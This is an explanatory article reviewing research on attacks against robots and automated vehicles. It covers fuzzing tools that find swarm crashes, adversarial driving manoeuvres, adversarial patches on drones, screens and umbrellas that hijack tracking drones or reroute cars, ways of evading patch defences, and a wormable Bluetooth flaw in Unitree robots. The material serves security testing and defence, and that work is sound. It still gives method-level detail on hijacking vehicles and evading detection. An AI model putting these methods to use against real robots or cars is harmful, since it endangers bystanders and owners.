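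Putting an object in the way is not enough to delay a swarm this much. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, the attacker added a false obstacle to a simulated warehouse robot's map at the point that would lengthen its route the most. This delayed the robot by only 36% on average, well short of the doubling that counts as failure here. In 8.7% of cases the obstacle appeared too late or in a poor place, and the robot got past with little disruption. An attack drone that arrives late can catch up with the swarm and try again.

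### How much the guidance helps

Jung and colleagues also ran the tests without their measure to find out whether it was useful. This simpler version still searched more closely around earlier failures but otherwise changed the attacker's position and strategy at random. It found 23 of the 42 flaws in the same time.

The full tool also covered 63.5% of the known patterns of influence, compared with 28.5% for random testing. That comparison is less convincing, because the tool is designed to search for new patterns, and covering more of them does not necessarily mean finding more faults.

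Part of the advantage came from knowing where to search. Random testing found 33 flaws when it was restricted to the area that SwarmFlawFinder had explored. The other nine depended on precise timing, such as approaching from a particular position just as the swarm turned. An attacker without a simulator would have trouble finding these nine, but may not need them, since random testing found more than half of the flaws.

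### Repairing the algorithms

Many of these flaws needed only small repairs. Making Adaptive Swarm's leader wait for stragglers took two lines of code, and letting SocraticSwarm reassign a crashed drone's task took ten. Other fixes only changed a setting, such as the distance at which a drone starts to avoid obstacles. After each fix, SwarmFlawFinder ran for another 24 hours and did not find the flaw again. The fixes added an average of 1.2% to 3.9% more time, depending on the algorithm. The developers confirmed the fixes for 34 of the 42 flaws.

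Combining the fixes was harder. For Adaptive Swarm, one fix made drones detect obstacles sooner and avoid them more strongly. On its own, it reduced runs with crashes from 708 to 126, but increased runs that stalled because the leader left others behind from 242 to 453. Some of this increase may come from missions that would previously have crashed before they could stall.

With all the fixes applied, Adaptive Swarm had no crashes, but 104 runs still stalled or were too slow. According to the paper's appendix, the cause was a conflict between stronger avoidance and the rule that drones must wait for one another (in the main text, the conflict is between a different pair of fixes). A drone that stays farther from obstacles falls behind more easily, and the others then have to wait for it. Jung and colleagues solved this by hand, setting the avoidance distance and strength halfway between the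 original and fixed values. The tool then found no failures in 24 hours. The fixes for Pietro's algorithm also conflicted when combined. Applying all the fixes together also took more time, up to 11.4% more for Adaptive Swarm.

A day without failures is encouraging but weak evidence that the repaired swarm is safe, because the same tool, using the same four strategies, found the flaws and checked the repairs. An attacker could move in other ways. The published fixes mostly change how early or how strongly a drone yields, or what the other drones do meanwhile. They don't address whether a drone should yield to a hostile machine at all.

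### How few algorithms anyone could test

Jung and colleagues began with 44 academic papers and 29 public code repositories. Only 17 of the papers came with source code, which left 46 algorithms, and 26 of those ran. They rejected 22 of the 26 for reasons such as swarm members that did not cooperate or software that could not add an outside drone, leaving four to test.

The group could not get commercial swarm software to test. It argues that its four algorithms perform tasks comparable to those of military and commercial swarms, but this doesn't show that those swarms have the same faults. Outsiders cannot check whether a company made the same mistakes or avoided them by testing its product far more thoroughly than a student tests a research project.

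Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) returned to these algorithms in *RSFuzz* but left out SocraticSwarm and Sciadro because both depended on outdated software. They added Howard's algorithm, a navigation program that Jung and colleagues had rejected because its drones did not cooperate.

### A more responsive attacker

An attacker in SwarmFlawFinder keeps the same strategy for the whole mission. Zhou and colleagues' tool, RSFuzz, instead chooses a new position for the attacker at every step, based on what the swarm is doing.

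It does this by scoring how comfortably the swarm meets five requirements: keeping clear of obstacles, staying below a speed limit, accelerating gently, keeping the right distance from neighbours and getting closer to the goal. For each drone, the tool calculates the margin by which it meets each requirement, scales the margins and adds them up. The average over all drones is the swarm's "robustness", and the attacker wants it to be as low as possible.

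RSFuzz also selects a drone to disturb. It links drones that are near each other, giving closer pairs stronger links, and picks the most influential one. A drone is influential if it has strong links to other influential drones. The tool then samples several positions near the chosen drone, simulates the swarm's response to each, and sends the attacker to the position where the swarm is least robust.

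Zhou and colleagues ran 2,000 missions for each combination of tool and algorithm. The table gives the share that failed and the total running time:

| Algorithm | SwarmFlawFinder | RSFuzz, one attacker | RSFuzz, several attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm, 4 drones | 76% in 53.9 hours | 90% in 43.6 hours | 97% in 20.5 hours |
| Pietro's, 15 drones | 85% in 82.3 hours | 98% in 67.5 hours | 99.7% in 29.8 hours |
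| Howard's, 6 drones | 29% in 7.9 hours | 52% in 7.4 hours | 66% in 6.8 hours |

Without an attacker, only 2% to 4% of these missions failed.

The version with several attackers is less realistic than the version with one. Only one attacker is active at a time, the victims react only to that one, and it can appear instantly at a new position. A real group of drones would need time to move, and the victims would react to all of them. The single-attacker version respects the drone's speed limit, so its results are better evidence of what an attack drone could achieve. The comparison with SwarmFlawFinder is also weakened because Zhou and colleagues had to rewrite that tool for Pietro's algorithm from its published description.

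RSFuzz found more distinct flaws than SwarmFlawFinder in all three algorithms. On Adaptive Swarm, it found 24 with one attacker and 25 with several, compared with 20 for SwarmFlawFinder. But it missed all three flaws that made Adaptive Swarm stall or slow down. Zhou and colleagues explain that the distance to obstacles dominated the score in this crowded setting, so the attacker caused crashes before a mission could run out of time. They suggest giving more weight to progress toward the goal.

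### Why position and timing matter so much

Zhou and colleagues also switched off parts of RSFuzz to see which ones mattered. In 2,000 missions with Adaptive Swarm, an attacker placed at random near a randomly chosen drone caused 278 failures. Choosing the most influential drone raised this to 373, and choosing the best position near a random drone raised it to 514. Doing both caused 1,803 failures.

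An outside drone that merely gets in the way is therefore far less dangerous than one that can predict the swarm's next move. RSFuzz predicts these moves by running the swarm's own algorithm. A real attacker would need a copy of that algorithm or an accurate model learned from observation, like the one in the trap attack. None of these experiments tested a learned model against a swarm.

Larger swarms were no safer. With one attacker, the failure rate for Adaptive Swarm rose from 90% with four drones to 99% with eight. Collisions between members made up 10% of the failures in the smaller swarm and 68% in the larger one, because crowded drones had less room to avoid both the attacker and each other. But a single crash counts as a failure of the whole mission, which may make large swarms look more fragile than they are. A search team of 20 drones could often finish its work after losing one.

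Zhou and colleagues used small Crazyflie drones to reproduce one collision. In Adaptive Swarm, one part of the program assigns each drone a place in the formation without considering obstacles, and another part steers around them. The attacker moved to the place assigned to one drone, which swerved to avoid the attacker and flew into the path of a neighbour.

The group also changed the distance at which drones begin to avoid obstacles. Reducing it from 15 to 10 centimetres led to more failures, particularly collisions between members. Increasing it to 20 centimetres reduced failures, but some missions ran out of time, which had not happened at 15 centimetres. Jung and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they combined their fixes.

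Other testing tools look for failures caused by false data instead of by a robot moving nearby. For example, *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a tool that gives swarm members false GPS positions.

### Driving so that an automated car makes a mistake

On a road, a hostile vehicle can also exploit the reactions of the machines around it, but traffic laws and the risk of a crash limit what it can do. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) searched for manoeuvres that make an automated car err while the attacking car appears to drive normally. They mention a 2020 video in which a passing car made a Tesla on Autopilot steer off the road until the Tesla's driver intervened. The passing car's driver looked aggressive or inconsiderate, but not necessarily malicious.

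Their tool, ACERO, controls the attacking car in a simulator. The attacker knows the victim's software and can measure its speed and relative position. It has to follow seven rules:

- obey traffic signals and signs
- stay on the correct side of the road
- never brake and accelerate at the same time
- use no more than 60% of the maximum throttle, braking or steering
- avoid collisions
- keep a safe distance behind other vehicles
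- keep a safe distance when changing lanes.

The attacker tries to make the victim break a safety requirement, for example by leaving its lane or failing to respond to a pedestrian. For most requirements, ACERO calculates the victim's safety margin from the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second would hit it in two seconds. If the car needs 1.5 seconds to react and stop, its margin is half a second. ACERO tries several commands for the attacking car, rewinding the simulation after each, and keeps the one that reduces the victim's margin the most.

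Song and colleagues used ACERO to look for attacks on two open-source driving systems. They tested openpilot, which assists a driver who must stay alert, on lane keeping and following another car. They tested Autoware, which can drive without human input in defined areas, on five other requirements. They found 219 successful attacks on openpilot in 2,000 tests (11%) and 122 on Autoware in 5,000 (2.4%). Because the requirements differed, these rates don't show which system is safer. In about 73% of the successful attacks, the victim hit something, most often another vehicle. In the rest, the victim left its lane without a collision.

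These rates are far below those for swarms, partly because the attacking car has to stay safe and obey the law, while an attack drone only has to avoid contact. Swarms also offer more targets, since a crash by any member counts as a success.

The 341 successful attacks fell into 28 groups of similar manoeuvres. In 13 of these groups, the attacking car blocked the victim's view. In one attack, it braked in front of an openpilot car just before a bend, then accelerated and turned. The victim, which had lost sight of the road for about a second, missed the bend, drove onto the pavement and hit a wall. A human driver would probably have remembered the bend, but openpilot used only a short history of camera images.

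In ten groups, the victim could see the scene but misinterpreted it. One attacking car pretended to change lanes near a stopped police car and then turned back. Autoware had predicted that the attacking car would turn right, and it transferred this prediction to the police car as the attacker passed. The victim then drove into the police car because Autoware had predicted that it would move away. Without the attacking car, the victim stopped in time.

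The last five groups involved planning errors in Autoware. One came from a setting that kept the car from slowing down for certain obstacles, and changing it prevented the crash.

The attacker may not have caused every success. An attacking car that chose its commands without guidance did about as well as ACERO at causing violations of the requirement to respond to pedestrians, cyclists and other moving objects. Song and colleagues found that Autoware often failed to track such small objects, whatever the attacking car did. The 29 violations of this requirement may therefore be due more to Autoware's perception than to hostile driving. Rerunning every test without the attacker, as SwarmFlawFinder does, would have separated these two causes.

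The manoeuvres also often failed when conditions changed. When the researchers replayed one attack from each group in 14 kinds of weather, the attacks worked in 37% of conditions against openpilot and 23% against Autoware. When they added random errors of up to 5% to the attacking car's commands, about a quarter of the replays succeeded. This sensitivity favours an automated attacker, which can repeat commands more precisely than a person. An attacker that watched the victim and corrected its course might do better still, but the replays did not include such corrections.

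All the tests were simulations, and none of the victims had automatic emergency braking. Song and colleagues accept that such braking would prevent some of the crashes, but doubt that it would prevent all of them, because it can miss pedestrians and cyclists, and standard tests cover only collisions straight ahead. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a different attack, in which a car drives normally in front of its victim while a screen on its rear shows misleading images.

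### Making other cars crash into each other

*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker at the front of a line of cars on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. The attacker wants to make the cars behind it crash into each other without being hit itself.

When a car is using this system to follow another, its acceleration is

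acceleration = Kₚ (gap − desired gap) + Kᵥ (speed of the car ahead − own speed),

where Kₚ and Kᵥ set the strength of the response. If the attacker speeds up, the gap grows and the car behind accelerates to close it. If the attacker then brakes hard, that car has to brake from a higher speed, and the next car reacts only after the one in front of it has slowed down. The attacker can leave itself enough room to avoid being hit while the cars further back run out of space.

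The group simulated four cars on a straight, busy motorway where nobody could change lanes. It compared two standard methods of searching for attacks, Bayesian optimisation and cross-entropy, with 100 runs for each combination of settings. When the attacker could choose how to accelerate and brake throughout the run, Bayesian optimisation found 1,594 successful attacks on cars starting from rest and 1,840 on cars already at a steady speed. Cross-entropy found 369 and 869. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues think the cross-entropy method needed more runs to find good attacks. A low count can therefore result from a poor search, even if the cars are vulnerable.

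In the group's simpler tests, where the attacker followed a fixed pattern, the cars travelled at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). Most successful attacks occurred when the gaps between cars were 5 to 7 metres. At 2 to 4 metres, the car behind usually hit the attacker as well, so short gaps gave the other cars some protection. The colliding cars differed in speed by 6 to 9 kilometres per hour on average, depending on the type of attack, but in the worst crash the difference was 25 kilometres per hour.

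The proposed defence is a longer gap between cars. Attacks were least successful when the gap was at least 11 metres, although higher speeds made some attacks possible at greater distances. Even 11 metres is very short for a motorway. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers it in 0.55 seconds, whereas human drivers are often advised to leave two seconds (40 metres at that speed). The results therefore apply mainly to cars that follow each other very closely to save road space or fuel.

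## Misleading a robot's camera from a moving platform

Most victims in the attacks described so far detected the attacker correctly but reacted badly. An attacking robot can also carry an image that makes the victim misinterpret its camera images. A drone may then misjudge a person's position by a metre, or a car may detect a stop sign that isn't there.

### How an adversarial patch works

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed image computed to make a neural network give a chosen wrong output. Engineers train a network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the training images. To make a patch, an attacker keeps those numbers fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels instead. The attacker pastes a starting image into many photographs, runs them through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the chosen one. The attacker then uses calculus to find the change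 to each pixel that would reduce this difference. After hundreds of small changes, the patch can strongly affect the network, even if a person sees only a meaningless pattern.

A real camera will see the patch from various distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers therefore resize, tilt and recolour the patch at random during the computation, a technique called "expectation over transformation".

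Computing the patch requires the victim's network, so this is a white-box attack. An attacker without that network can compute the patch on a similar one, but it may not transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a way to make transfer more likely by using two known detectors and simulating many physical conditions. According to the paper, earlier physical tests covered only limited scenarios.

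### Keeping the patch in view

A patch that fools a network in a single photograph may have no effect on a moving car, because driving software combines many frames before it acts and the car soon passes a patch on a wall. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to test a stop-sign pattern hidden in a picture of a red flower on pedestrians' T-shirts. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, partly because a T-shirt is much smaller than a stop sign. Two pedestrians who each wore half of a larger picture also failed when they stood still, but they stopped the car in up to half of the runs when they walked beside the road at about the car's speed.

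Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, showed the patch on a seven-inch screen on the side of a robot car. This car approached a junction at the same time as the victim, another robot car. The screen made the victim's detector read a nearby, untouched traffic sign as a stop sign, so that the victim would wait and the attacker could go first.

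The group computed separate patches for near, middle and far distances, and the attacker switched between them as the cars moved. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector reported a stop sign, from about 1,000 frames for each type of sign:

| Real sign | Switching patches | One patch on the screen | Printed patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
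| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement over the printed patch came from using a screen, and switching added another 3 to 10 percentage points. Patches worked on the real screen only when the group had first modelled how the victim's camera would record the screen's colours.

*Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes a car whose patches changed as the camera moved around it. These patches misled a detector in up to 90% of video frames. An attacker that moves can also choose where the patch appears in the victim's view and correct its own position when the victim reacts.

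### A drone that leads another drone away from a person

In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues proposed mounting the patch on a drone. The victim is a tiny Crazyflie drone that follows a person using a public neural network called PULP-Frontnet. The network takes a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels and estimates the person's pose, meaning their position relative to the victim and the direction they face. The victim then moves to keep the person in the centre of its view, so an attacker who changes the estimate also changes where the victim flies.

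The attacker first chooses several false positions for the person, such as one metre ahead and one metre to the left. It then looks for a patch P, and for a size and place in the image for each false position, that make this error as small as possible:

L = (1/N) Σ Σ ‖p̄ₖ − f(C, P, Tₖ)‖, summed over all N images C and all false positions k.

Here p̄ₖ is the pose the attacker wants the network to predict, and f(C, P, Tₖ) is the pose it predicts when patch P appears in image C with the size and location Tₖ. The error is the distance between the two poses, summed over the false positions and averaged over the images. If the attacker wants (1, 1, 0) and the network predicts (1.3, 0.6, 0), the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres.

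The attacker also uses the values of Tₖ to determine where to fly. The patch looks larger when the attacker is closer to the victim and further left when the attacker moves left. Hanfeld and colleagues leave out tilted patches because an ordinary drone can't choose its tilt independently of its movement.

The group compared three ways of choosing the patch and its placements. The joint method adjusts both together. The split method alternates between them and tries many random placements to avoid settling on mediocre ones. The hybrid method starts jointly and then refines the placements. All three beat a method that kept random placements fixed. The hybrid method had the lowest error, 42% below the joint method, but took about 30 times as long.

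This first paper tested a single patch on stored images. The patch worked best with up to four false positions. It also worked better when the computation started from a photograph of a face than from a blank square, although the finished patch no longer looked human.

*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to several patches and tested it in flight. One drone can carry up to four patches on the sides of a box and turn to show the one it needs. For each false position, the calculation gives more weight to the patches that already come close to producing it. If two patches miss by 0.2 and 1.2 metres, their weights are about 73% and 27%, so the next changes mostly improve the first patch. In tests on stored images, three patches gave much better control than one, but five improved it little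 further. Poses that were rare in the network's training images, such as a person well above or below the drone, were harder to produce.

During the attack, the attacking drone repeats four steps:

1. For each usable pair of patch and false position, it calculates where the victim would fly if the network predicted exactly that position.
2. It picks the pair that would bring the victim closest to the place where the attacker wants it.
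3. It uses the properties of the victim's camera to work out where to hover relative to the victim, and which way to turn, so that the right patch appears with the right size and place.
4. It combines this with the victim's current position and heading to get its own destination, and flies there.

Suppose the attacker wants to move the victim 0.5 metres to the left, and the available pairs would move it 0.3 metres left, 0.9 metres left or 1 metre right. The attacker chooses the first, observes where the victim goes and calculates again. This method requires up-to-date positions for both drones in a shared coordinate system, which an attacker outside a laboratory would have to measure for itself.

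### The test flights

In the flights, the attacker had two patches and five false positions. It tried to make the victim follow a smooth curve that went no more than 0.5 metres to either side, with the height and forward position fixed. The table shows how far the victim was from this path:

| Present with the victim | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
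| Attacker only | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Person and attacker | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

In the baseline (first row), with no attacker present, the victim followed the person and its average distance from the attacker's path, the error, was 0.57 metres. With only the attacker present, the error was 18% lower. With both present it was 40% lower than the baseline, but Hanfeld and colleagues attribute part of this reduction to the person. In the second half, the victim responded to the person instead of the attacker, and the person happened to walk a route that kept the victim near the path. They attribute the high errors overall to drag from the patch, which prevented the attacker from flying fast.

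The path was also easy to stay close to. A drone hovering at its midpoint would never be more than 0.5 metres away, and its mean error would be about 0.32 metres if the path was a sine wave. This is slightly lower than the best result in the table, so the averages alone are not enough to establish that the victim followed the path.

The group reports no flight in which the attacking drone carried a blank panel, and does not give the number of repeated flights. A blank panel would have been a useful comparison because the first paper found that even an unaltered picture of a person shifted the network's predictions when it appeared in the right place. Some of the effect may come from having any large object in front of the camera. The flights are reasonable evidence that a flying print can distract a drone from the person it is following, but weak evidence for the "full control" that both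 papers describe.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also object that a drone holding a large printed pattern in front of another drone looks suspicious to anyone watching.

### Leading a car to a different destination

JackZebra, the attack in *Beyond Crash*, uses a screen on the back of a car to lead an automated car to a place the attacker has chosen. The screen attracts less attention because some vehicles already carry digital advertising. The attacking car drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim, which continues to drive normally, so a passenger who doesn't know the city may not notice the change of route.

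The attacker prepares five patches in advance, each meant to make the victim steer in a different direction: 18 or 6 degrees left, straight ahead, or 6 or 18 degrees right. To make each patch reliable, the attacker alternates between improving it and searching for the small changes to the background and navigation signals that weaken it most.

On the road, the attacking car watches the victim through a rear camera and estimates its distance from its apparent width:

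distance = focal length × real width / width in the image.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide that appears 150 pixels wide is 12 metres away. If it also appears 5 degrees off the camera's centre line, it is about 12 × sin 5° = 1.05 metres to the side. The attacker adds its own distance from the planned route, which it gets from GPS, to find how far the victim is from that route. It then calculates

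steering correction = −k₁ × distance from the route − k₂ × error in heading,

where k₁ and k₂ set the strength of the response, and shows the patch closest to the result. It changes the patch only when the desired angle has changed by more than about 4 degrees, so that small measurement errors don't make the screen flicker. At red lights and stop signs, the attacker stops and turns the screen off to let the victim obey the signal by itself.

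The group tested this in a simulator on 39 routes with one to three junctions. At every junction, the attacker tried to divert the victim from its planned route. The attack brought the victim to within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination on 34 routes with SimLingo, a driving model that combines vision and language, and on 34 with TCP, a smaller model. Across both models, it succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts with one junction but only 20 of 26 with three, because the victim kept trying to return to its own route. Some attempts failed because the simulator crashed. Others failed because traffic or a red light interfered with the attacker's position in front of the victim, or because the road was too narrow.

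On one route, the group also varied the weather and light. The victim completed the attacker's route in 11 of 14 conditions. Heavy rain blurred the patch in two of the failures, and glare from a low sun changed its colours in the third.

Patches computed on one version of the TCP model also worked on two other versions. Over four routes, the victim covered 79% to 100% of the attacker's route. The three versions are closely related, so the result is little evidence of whether the patches would work on a car with unfamiliar software.

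Like the drone flights, the simulations lack a no-patch comparison, since the group reports no run with the lead car's screen blank. A driving model trained in ordinary traffic might sometimes follow the car ahead through a junction without any patch. A physical test with small model cars partly answers this concern. When the attacker displayed the "left" patch on a phone, the victim steered an average of 20.5 degrees left, and with the "right" patch it steered an average of 13.1 degrees right, so the image clearly affected the steering. But the attacker showed the patches in a fixed order, so this test included neither the feedback loop nor a destination.

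### A person with an umbrella

A human attacker can exploit a tracking drone with much simpler equipment. In the attack by Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, a person opens an umbrella with an adversarial pattern and points it at the drone that is following them. The drone normally draws a box around its target and keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. The pattern makes the box shrink to a small part of the umbrella. The drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer, until

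final distance = λ × r × starting distance,

where λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person and r is the size of the box relative to the umbrella. With λ = 0.6 and r = 0.5, a drone that started 10 metres away would stop at 3 metres.

The group also designed patterns that draw the drone even closer as it approaches. A closer camera picks up finer detail in the patterns, and that detail shrinks the box again. The drone's own movement creates this closed loop, so the attacker can stand still.

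In the closed-loop tests of this design, someone carried the drone, for safety, instead of letting it fly freely. They started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and moved toward the umbrella until the box regained its original size. On both trackers tested, the drone came within half a metre of the umbrella every time with the progressive patterns and never with ordinary ones.

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and never crashed, but it came within 9 metres in six flights, close enough to catch with a net, and within 6 metres in three. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which follow people at about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Only one umbrella worked on these drones. Its pattern resembled a standing person and did not use the progressive design,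 so that design remains untested on commercial products.

The umbrella attack has stronger physical evidence than either robot attack, because it was tested in repeated flights against unmodified products. A person with an umbrella also has an easier task than an attacking drone, since the victim drone is already tracking them and an umbrella needs neither a battery nor an outside view of the victim's position. The umbrella is also less conspicuous, and in a survey of 200 people, 5.9% found its pattern suspicious. But a person can only draw the victim toward themselves, and only if it has chosen them as its target. An attacking robot can approach a victim that is following someone else and try to lead it elsewhere.

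### Checking the camera against other sensors

A second sensor can expose a false image if the attacker can't mislead both. In the drone attack, a distance sensor pointed at the person's apparent position might detect nothing there. Designers could also program a tracking drone to keep a minimum distance from any object, regardless of its camera's output. This would prevent the umbrella crashes, although a hostile drone could still lead the victim sideways. Neither group tested such a check.

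A sensor check that only confirms an object's position is easier to pass. Chahe and colleagues assumed that the victim would compare its camera detections with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. They therefore computed their patches to make the false stop sign appear exactly where the real sign stood. LiDAR would detect an object there, but it can't read a sign. *Beyond Crash* also cites earlier attacks that misled a camera and LiDAR together, using either specially shaped objects or false laser signals that matched the camera's detections.

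For route hijacking, the JackZebra paper suggests comparing the camera with maps, satellite navigation and motion sensors. A car should then be able to detect that it has gone straight on where its route required a left turn. However, the simulated victims already received satellite positions and navigation targets, and the patches still changed their route. Their driving models combined all of this information in one network, so the patch could outweigh the rest. A separate program that compared the car's position with its planned route would be harder to influence through the camera, but nobody has yet tested one against JackZebra.

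### Checking for consistency over time

Other defences look for detections that change in implausible ways. Xie and colleagues tested two of them on recorded video, first with their original patterns and then with patterns adapted to each defence:

| Defence | What it checks | Alarm rate, original attack | Alarm rate, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Whether the box has the shape and movement of a pedestrian | 60.7% | 2.8% |
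| VOGUES | Whether a separate person detector and a body-pose estimator agree with the tracker | 88.8% | 52.4% |

To defeat PercepGuard, the group made the false box keep the proportions of a person. To defeat VOGUES, it computed a pattern that misled the tracker, detector and pose estimator together. These adaptations reduced the attack's effectiveness by at most about ten percentage points, and increased it against one tracker.

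VOGUES still flagged the attack about half the time, but it flagged a plain umbrella 66.3% of the time. An operator who had to tolerate ordinary umbrellas would probably have to tolerate the attack too.

A third defence, VisionGuard, monitors the drone's motion for sudden changes. In simulated flights it missed the attack at every alarm threshold tested, including some at which normal tracking triggered false alarms. A tracker's output changes gradually from frame to frame, and the drone's approach is also gradual, so there is no sudden change to detect.

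Smooth motion also makes JackZebra harder to detect. In *Beyond Crash*, hijacked cars braked hard less than half as often as cars driving the same routes normally, and reversed their steering about as often as those cars did. They ran no red lights, but at two of five stop signs they failed to make a second stop after the attacker had moved off, which an observer could mistake for ordinary careless driving.

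### Finding and removing the patch

The most direct defence is to find the patch in the image and erase or blur it before the image reaches the network. One method, local gradient smoothing (LGS), blurs areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. It takes only about 10 milliseconds per image, fast enough for a car. On 14 routes with one junction, it reduced JackZebra's successes from 13 to 9. On the four additional routes where the attack failed, the victim still covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away near the end.

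The attacker in that test had not adapted its patches to LGS. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can evade LGS by computing smoother patches, so LGS probably protects less well than the four prevented hijackings suggest.

One benchmark covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 94,000 images. Patches that hid people from detectors lowered the average detection score to about 31 out of 100, and nine of the defences raised it to between 56 and 77. When the attacker knew the defence, results varied widely. SAC, which uses another network to locate and remove patches, was easy to bypass. PAD held up well, but it needs about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving robot. In physical tests, it also sometimes mistook people for patches.

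Two other methods, Jedi and Zmask, look for features that a patch needs in order to work, such as an unusually large amount of visual detail, so an attacker who removes these features also weakens the patch. Both held up fairly well against attackers who adapted to them, but they were among the weaker defences even before attackers adapted.

Larger patches are harder to defend against. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. It no longer helped against an adapted patch 1.5 times the usual width. They then computed one pattern against several defended networks together and printed it on a shirt and trousers. The clothes hid two wearers from an undefended detector in 96% of images, and in more than 64% with each of nine defences. An attacking car can carry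 a large screen fairly easily, but a small drone can't, as the drag on the attacker in the Crazyflie flights showed.

In physical tests by Zheng and colleagues, the attacks weakened as the camera moved away from the patch, and the defences performed worst when the camera viewed the patch within 30 degrees of straight on. An attacker that moves with its victim can keep the patch close to the camera and within that angle.

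Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee that patches will fail however the attacker adapts, but only up to a limited number and size of patches. In the benchmark they scored well below the best uncertified methods, and the computing that one of them, ObjectSeeker, needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. Certified defences exist for object detectors and image classifiers, but Xie and colleagues know of none for the trackers that drones use to follow people.

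## Carrying radio attacks and malware from robot to robot

An attacker can also reach a robot through Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, the radio links that owners use to set up and control it. Anyone in range who finds a flaw in a link may be able to do the same. An attacking robot can carry the transmitter into range. If the attack gives full control of the victim, the victim can then carry the attack to the next robot.

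### Short range as a defence

In open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a signal sent from 100 metres away arrives 100 times weaker than the same signal sent from 10 metres. Walls weaken it further. A directional antenna makes up for some of the loss, but to attack a short-range link such as Bluetooth, a person usually has to get near the device. If the device stays in a locked building, the fence and guards that keep people away also protect its radio.

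Security researchers allow for this protection when they score a flaw's severity. The usual scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and gives a lower score if the attacker has to be nearby. In *CVE-2025-35027*, the security group AHA! (2025) scored a Bluetooth flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree at 7.3. By the same formula, the flaw would score 8.1 if an attacker could reach it over the internet. The lower score makes sense for a device in a locked room, but it makes less sense for one that shares a building with other walking robots or sits below a roof where a drone can land.

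In the summer of 2022, attackers reportedly used two modified drones to attack the network of a financial company on the US East Coast. According to Dark Reading's *Airborne Drones Are Dropping Cyber-Spy Exploits in the Wild*, staff noticed unusual traffic on the network and traced the Wi-Fi signal to the roof, where they found the drones. A DJI Phantom carried a device for intercepting Wi-Fi connections, and a larger DJI Matrice 600 carried a small laptop, batteries, a 4G modem and more Wi-Fi equipment. The attackers had targeted an internal web page to get login details. The equipment probably cost no more than $15,000.

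This account comes from one security researcher, Greg Linares, who posted it on Twitter that October without naming the company. Security Intelligence's *Why consumer drones represent a special cybersecurity risk* adds that Linares had the information second-hand. Linares also mentioned two earlier drone attacks, but Dark Reading cites no other witness to any of them. The method is plausible and the equipment is easy to buy, but the evidence for the incident is weak. The target was also an office network, so the case is evidence that drones can carry radio attacks, but not that they have used them against other robots.

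### The 2025 Unitree disclosure

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. The US government's record, NIST's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025), lists the same four models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot through the link that owners use to connect it to Wi-Fi.

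Makris and Finisterre published only one attack, a demonstration that reboots the robot. They also described the flaw as "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find others in Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. They inferred this possibility from the flaw, and IEEE Spectrum mentions no test of it.

AHA! describes how such an infection could begin. Police have reportedly used Unitree robots in hostage situations and to defuse bombs. A criminal at the scene could hijack a police robot and walk it toward other vulnerable robots, and it would infect them as they came into range.

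The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May. According to AHA!, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. It stopped responding that month, and the researchers decided to publish. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw described in its notice.

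Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. But he added that owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

Later that year, hackers at the GEEKCon contest in Shanghai showed that one robot could infect another. According to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, a hijacked robot used a short-range radio signal to infect a second robot that was not connected to any network. An isolated Wi-Fi network would not have protected the second robot.

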